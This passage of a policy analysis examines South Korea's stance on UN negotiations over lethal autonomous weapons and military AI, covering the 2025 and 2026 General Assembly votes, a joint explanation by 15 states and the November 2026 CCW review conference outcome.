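South Korea and its partners make two main arguments for Geneva: the GGE has military, technical and legal expertise and years of work behind it, and it has the best chance of reaching an outcome every state could accept. In den Bosch similarly argued for a slower agreement "with everybody on board" over a quick one with little support among militarily significant states.

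The opposing argument is that consensus may produce no agreement at all. Human Rights Watch says that India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly used the consensus rule to block proposals for treaty negotiations. The rule can also delay routine business. At the November 2024 meeting for which South Korea wrote its working paper, Russia blocked the rules of procedure and the dispute took up much of a day, according to Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024). The Arms Control Association reports that Brazil told the GGE in August 2024 that consensus "should not be an excuse" for delay and that states should explore "all avenues".

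The benefits of consensus are also smaller than its defenders sometimes imply. Russia could agree to a protocol in Geneva and then decline to join it, in which case it would not be bound. The main advantage of consensus is that major powers are more likely to join a protocol they helped write, but by May 2025 it was unclear whether they were willing to write one.

Another problem is that at least 65 UN members do not belong to the CCW. South Korea's group pointed out that these states can attend the GGE as observers or join the treaty. But observers have no part in the GGE's consensus, and each state that joins gets a veto, which makes agreement no easier. Human Rights Watch adds that the CCW has focused on military and legal questions under IHL and neglected human rights and police use of these weapons. In den Bosch acknowledged that initiatives outside the GGE broaden the discussion, because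 the GGE has a narrow mandate and few meeting days.

The claim that an outside process would be a step backwards is more plausible for treaty negotiations than for the May consultations. Parallel negotiations could produce rival drafts that divide governments' attention, and a state that disliked the Geneva text could use the New York one as a reason to wait. The consultations were two days of talks without a draft and could hardly have had either effect. South Korea and its partners were probably worried about what the Assembly would ask for next. Kmentt wanted the GGE to start negotiations as soon as possible while the Assembly built political pressure, so even Austria was not proposing to abandon Geneva.

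## The 2025 and 2026 resolutions

In 2025 the United States voted against the Austrian-led resolution for the first time. South Korea did not vote with its ally, but it joined 14 other states in attaching conditions to any future negotiations. In November 2026 the CCW parties agreed to develop rules on autonomous weapons by 2028, on terms that seem to meet those conditions.

### What resolution 80/57 asks for

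The 2025 text, resolution 80/57, mostly concerns the CCW talks in Geneva. Operative paragraph 3 calls on the CCW parties to work towards completing the GGE's set of elements for an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". Paragraph 2 also places the work within the objectives of the CCW. Paragraph 1 encourages states to hold "further exchanges" without specifying a place or date, and paragraph 4 puts the topic on the General Assembly's 2026 agenda.

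The 2025 text omits most of the provisions on which South Korea had abstained in 2024. It arranges no new consultations in New York and no longer lists international criminal law among the laws that apply. It still mentions the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty, but now also notes his remark that the work in the CCW "is moving in the right direction".

In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots, which supports a treaty, called the resolution a "modest approach" and regretted that it neither started negotiations nor scheduled more consultations. Austria and 30 other states sponsored the resolution, but South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands did not.

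### How the three countries voted

The First Committee approved the draft on 6 November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The plenary vote on 1 December was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted no in plenary, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained.

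South Korea and the Netherlands neither voted no nor abstained, so they either voted yes or did not vote. They almost certainly voted yes, because both delegations would have been present that morning for the Assembly's vote on the two countries' own resolution on military AI.

Between the 2024 and 2025 plenary votes, the number of no votes rose from 3 to 6, while abstentions fell from 15 to 7. Of the eastern European states that had abstained in the committee in 2024, only Poland abstained in plenary in 2025.

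### Operative paragraph 3 as an example of a paragraph vote

The committee voted separately on eleven paragraphs of the 2025 draft, and paragraph 3 drew the most no votes.

Reaching Critical Will records that the United States, Iran and Russia requested votes on the draft or parts of it. The committee kept paragraph 3 by 135 votes to 5, with 13 abstentions, and then voted on the whole draft. In plenary, the Assembly also voted on the paragraph first, keeping it by 138 votes to 5, with 14 abstentions, before voting on the whole draft.

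The whole draft received 21 more yes votes in the committee than paragraph 3 did, but 16 fewer states took part in the vote on the paragraph, and there were only five more abstentions. The gap does not show that 21 governments supported the resolution but objected to negotiations, because small delegations in particular may miss some of a long series of votes without meaning anything by it.

Russia said beforehand that it would vote against paragraph 3, and the United States criticized that paragraph in particular. The Netherlands, which wants a binding CCW protocol, probably voted yes, as it had in every paragraph vote in 2024.

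South Korea's vote is harder to guess because it supported the first half of the paragraph, about completing the GGE's work, but had conditions for the second half, about negotiations. It could reasonably have voted yes or abstained, and the totals don't show which it did.

### The joint explanation and South Korea's working paper

South Korea's conditions are in a joint explanation that the United Kingdom delivered on 4 November on behalf of 15 states, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025). Besides South Korea and the United Kingdom, the states were Australia, Bulgaria, Canada, Czechia, Estonia, Finland, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Sweden and Türkiye.

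The group included every state behind the draft articles except the United States, which had delivered the group explanation a year earlier. The Netherlands, France and Germany did not join either, although France and Germany had signed the statement in favour of the GGE with South Korea in May.

The 15 states thanked Austria and supported the call on the GGE to complete its work. They then set two conditions for any future negotiations:

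- the negotiations must take place within the framework of the CCW;
- they must not prejudge the nature of their outcome.

The first condition rules out a treaty process in the General Assembly or one that willing states organise on their own. Under the second, governments could start negotiating without first agreeing that the result will be a treaty. Paragraph 3 does not rule this out, but it omits the phrase "without prejudging its nature", which appears in the GGE's mandate. The group quoted that part of the mandate in full, presumably to put the phrase back on the record.

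This goes slightly further than South Korea's earlier statements. Its 2024 submission to the Secretary-General did not mention negotiations on an instrument. The statement it later signed treats negotiations as a possibility and specifies where they should take place, but does not call for them to start. The states behind the statement did not all vote the same way on the resolution in plenary, where Poland and Türkiye abstained.

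South Korea repeated its position later that month in a working paper for the annual meeting of the CCW parties. It wrote that states should redouble their efforts to build consensus in the last year of the GGE's mandate and focus on that mandate "rather than hastily reaching a one-sided conclusion". By referring readers to the joint explanation for details, it confirmed that it supported the British statement.

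The paper does not identify the one-sided conclusion. It is most likely a demand made at the GGE's September 2025 session, where 42 states, not including South Korea, said they were ready to negotiate an instrument based on the rolling text and called on the group to begin. In South Korea's view, starting negotiations before the group had agreed on the elements would let one camp decide in advance whether there should be a treaty. The 42 states could reply that the purpose of negotiations is to finish the text.

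The working paper also expresses "deep regret" that recent annual meetings of the CCW, South Korea's preferred forum, had not achieved their purpose and that the 2025 meeting had shrunk to a single day. It contains a request that governments pay their contributions in full and on time, and a hope that the "current political impasse" will end. South Korea wanted to repair the CCW through the 2026 review conference, but a critic could cite the same problems as a reason not to make the CCW the only place for negotiations.

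### Why the United States changed its vote

Also on 4 November, the American delegate gave several reasons for opposing the resolution. The delegate said the United States had voted against it, but the chair had postponed the vote, and the committee held it two days later.

The United States objected mainly to paragraph 3 and to a paragraph in the preamble that praises the GGE's progress and calls the rolling text "a significant milestone". It said the language of these paragraphs did not reflect what the CCW parties had agreed. It also objected that the resolution endorsed the May consultations, "which were not helpful", and that the Assembly would return to the topic in 2026 before anyone knew the result of the review conference. The United States said it strongly supported the GGE and wanted a consensus outcome there.

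Some of this continues policy from 2023, when the United States opposed a parallel process and early treaty negotiations. A government with those views has a real reason to like the 2025 text less, because it includes the phrase "with a view to future negotiations".

But the wording probably doesn't explain everything. In 2024 the United States voted for two days of consultations in New York, and the 2025 resolution did not schedule any. South Korea and its partners also worried that paragraph 3 would prejudge the outcome, and responded by explaining how they interpreted it. The United States could have done the same, or voted against the paragraph and for the rest.

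The change of government in Washington in January 2025 probably mattered more. Two days after its statement on autonomous weapons, the American delegation explained its vote on the South Korean and Dutch resolution on military AI by saying that the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" (United Nations, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). The delegation did not cite this policy when explaining its vote on autonomous weapons, but a government that holds it has little reason to support a UN resolution on either subject.

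In the same session, the United States voted against the resolution on the treaty banning cluster munitions after years of abstaining. It objected to the resolution's criticism of states that leave such treaties. It also broke the consensus on a text about environmental norms in arms control.

Russia objected to paragraph 3 on similar grounds, saying the sponsors were revising the GGE's mandate by treating the start of negotiations as its ultimate objective. Russia and the United States still disagreed about the purpose of the Geneva talks. Russia saw no need to adapt international law to these weapons, while the United States spoke of reaching consensus on "a future instrument and other measures".

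### The South Korean and Dutch resolution on military AI

South Korea has been much more willing to involve the General Assembly in military AI in general. South Korea and the Netherlands first submitted a resolution on the subject in 2024, and the Assembly adopted it that December as resolution 79/239. Russia voted against it and Belarus abstained.

Military AI overlaps with autonomous weapons but is a wider subject. If the border gun's software only alerts a soldier, the gun is not an autonomous weapon, but the software is still military AI. So is a program that sorts satellite images or predicts when a truck will need repairs. Conversely, a gun that fires at anything that trips a simple sensor may be an autonomous weapon without containing anything we would now call AI.

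The two countries presented a second version in 2025. Its main addition was a three-day meeting in Geneva in 2026 for states to discuss the opportunities and risks of military AI and possible rules. The meeting would be open to all UN members, international organisations, the ICRC, researchers, campaigners and companies. The Dutch delegate described a step-by-step approach that did "not presume a fixed endpoint".

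| | Autonomous weapons | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Austria | Netherlands and South Korea |
| Committee vote, 6 November 2025 | 156-5-8 | 163-5-5 |
| Plenary vote, 1 December 2025 | 164-6-7 | 167-5-5 |
| United States in plenary | No | No |
| New meetings | Encourages exchanges, schedules none | Three days in Geneva in 2026 |

These plans look a lot like the New York consultations on autonomous weapons, on which South Korea had abstained a year earlier. Both were short, informal and open to outsiders, and neither had a mandate to negotiate. In *General Statement on the Draft Resolutions in Cluster 5* (Kim, 2025), South Korea's ambassador even argued that the First Committee had "an important role to play" in AI and international security, and mentioned a debate on the subject that South Korea had convened in the Security Council that September.

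South Korea probably treated the two subjects differently because autonomous weapons already have the GGE, while no similar group covers military AI as a whole. It did not want the Assembly to compete with an existing negotiation, but was happy for it to start a discussion where no forum existed. Belarus and Russia did not accept that military AI lacked a forum. Belarus wanted to use existing bodies, including the GGE, and Russia suggested the UN Disarmament Commission. Their position is close to South Korea's own argument about autonomous weapons.

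The United States objected more broadly, fearing that the resolution would lead to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology and over American forces. This fear seems exaggerated, since the meeting would produce only a factual summary, though the sponsors had left open what might follow. The United States also said that discussing the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation, and that human rights law was not relevant to the topic.

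The roll calls in the UN Secretariat's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) show that the United States voted against at least eight paragraphs and abstained on at least four. It voted for operative paragraph 4, which Russia had criticised for promoting selective meetings such as the REAIM summits. This fits the American delegate's remark that the United States welcomed engagement on military AI outside the UN.

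Some states that voted yes thought the text was too weak. Mexico complained about resistance to clear references to human control. It also disliked the phrase "responsible use", because UN members had not agreed what it meant and the sponsors seemed to be defining it for them. Egypt, which belonged to the group that helped prepare the resolution, said that references to human control should not be "thinned out" and that the opportunities of military AI should not be given the same weight as its risks.

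The partnership is therefore weak evidence that South Korea and the Netherlands agree on autonomous weapons. They can lead a resolution together because it starts a discussion on military AI and leaves the result open. The Netherlands also wants a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, while South Korea has publicly committed itself only to the discussion.

### The Geneva text and the 2026 vote

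From 31 August to 4 September 2026, the GGE held its last session under the three-year mandate. On 5 September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report carried by Geo News. AFP called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

South Korea had asked for this order, with an agreed text first and a decision about negotiations afterwards. The agreed text also weakens the claim that consensus in Geneva could never produce anything, since neither the United States nor Russia had used its veto. However, agreeing on a definition of the weapons is easier than agreeing on what to prohibit, and a government can accept a definition while opposing a treaty.

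In October 2026 the First Committee approved that year's resolution on autonomous weapons. The title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the number of yes votes, seven more than in the 2025 committee vote. South Korea had supported the three previous resolutions and was probably among the 163, as was the Netherlands, but the total does not show how either voted or whether the United States again voted no.

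### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW parties considered negotiations at their review conference in November. Guterres asked them in a video message to move towards a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). His deadline for finishing such an instrument was then about six weeks away.

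At the end of the conference, the parties committed to develop regulations by 2028 but left open whether these would be legally binding. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Russian opposition weakened the agreement and that rights groups had wanted more. CNA (2026), under the same headline, also names the United States among the large arms producers whose opposition weakened it.

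South Korea got both things it had asked for in the joint explanation of 2025. The work stays in the CCW, and the parties have not decided in advance what form the result will take. With those two conditions met, South Korea could accept either a treaty or a set of guidelines. It has not said which it would prefer, so its position does not show that it wanted the weaker version.

The outcome was less satisfactory for the Netherlands, which wants a binding protocol. It can still argue for one until 2028, and it avoided a breakdown that might have pushed treaty supporters out of the CCW. The United States lost little by letting the talks continue, since it kept the subject in the forum it prefers and did not commit to a treaty.

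South Korea's preference for Geneva now depends on what the parties do with the extra two years. If Russia or the United States blocks binding rules in 2028, supporters of a treaty will have a stronger case for negotiating elsewhere. South Korea would then have to either join talks outside the CCW, which its group ruled out in 2025, or accept rules that leave compliance to each government.
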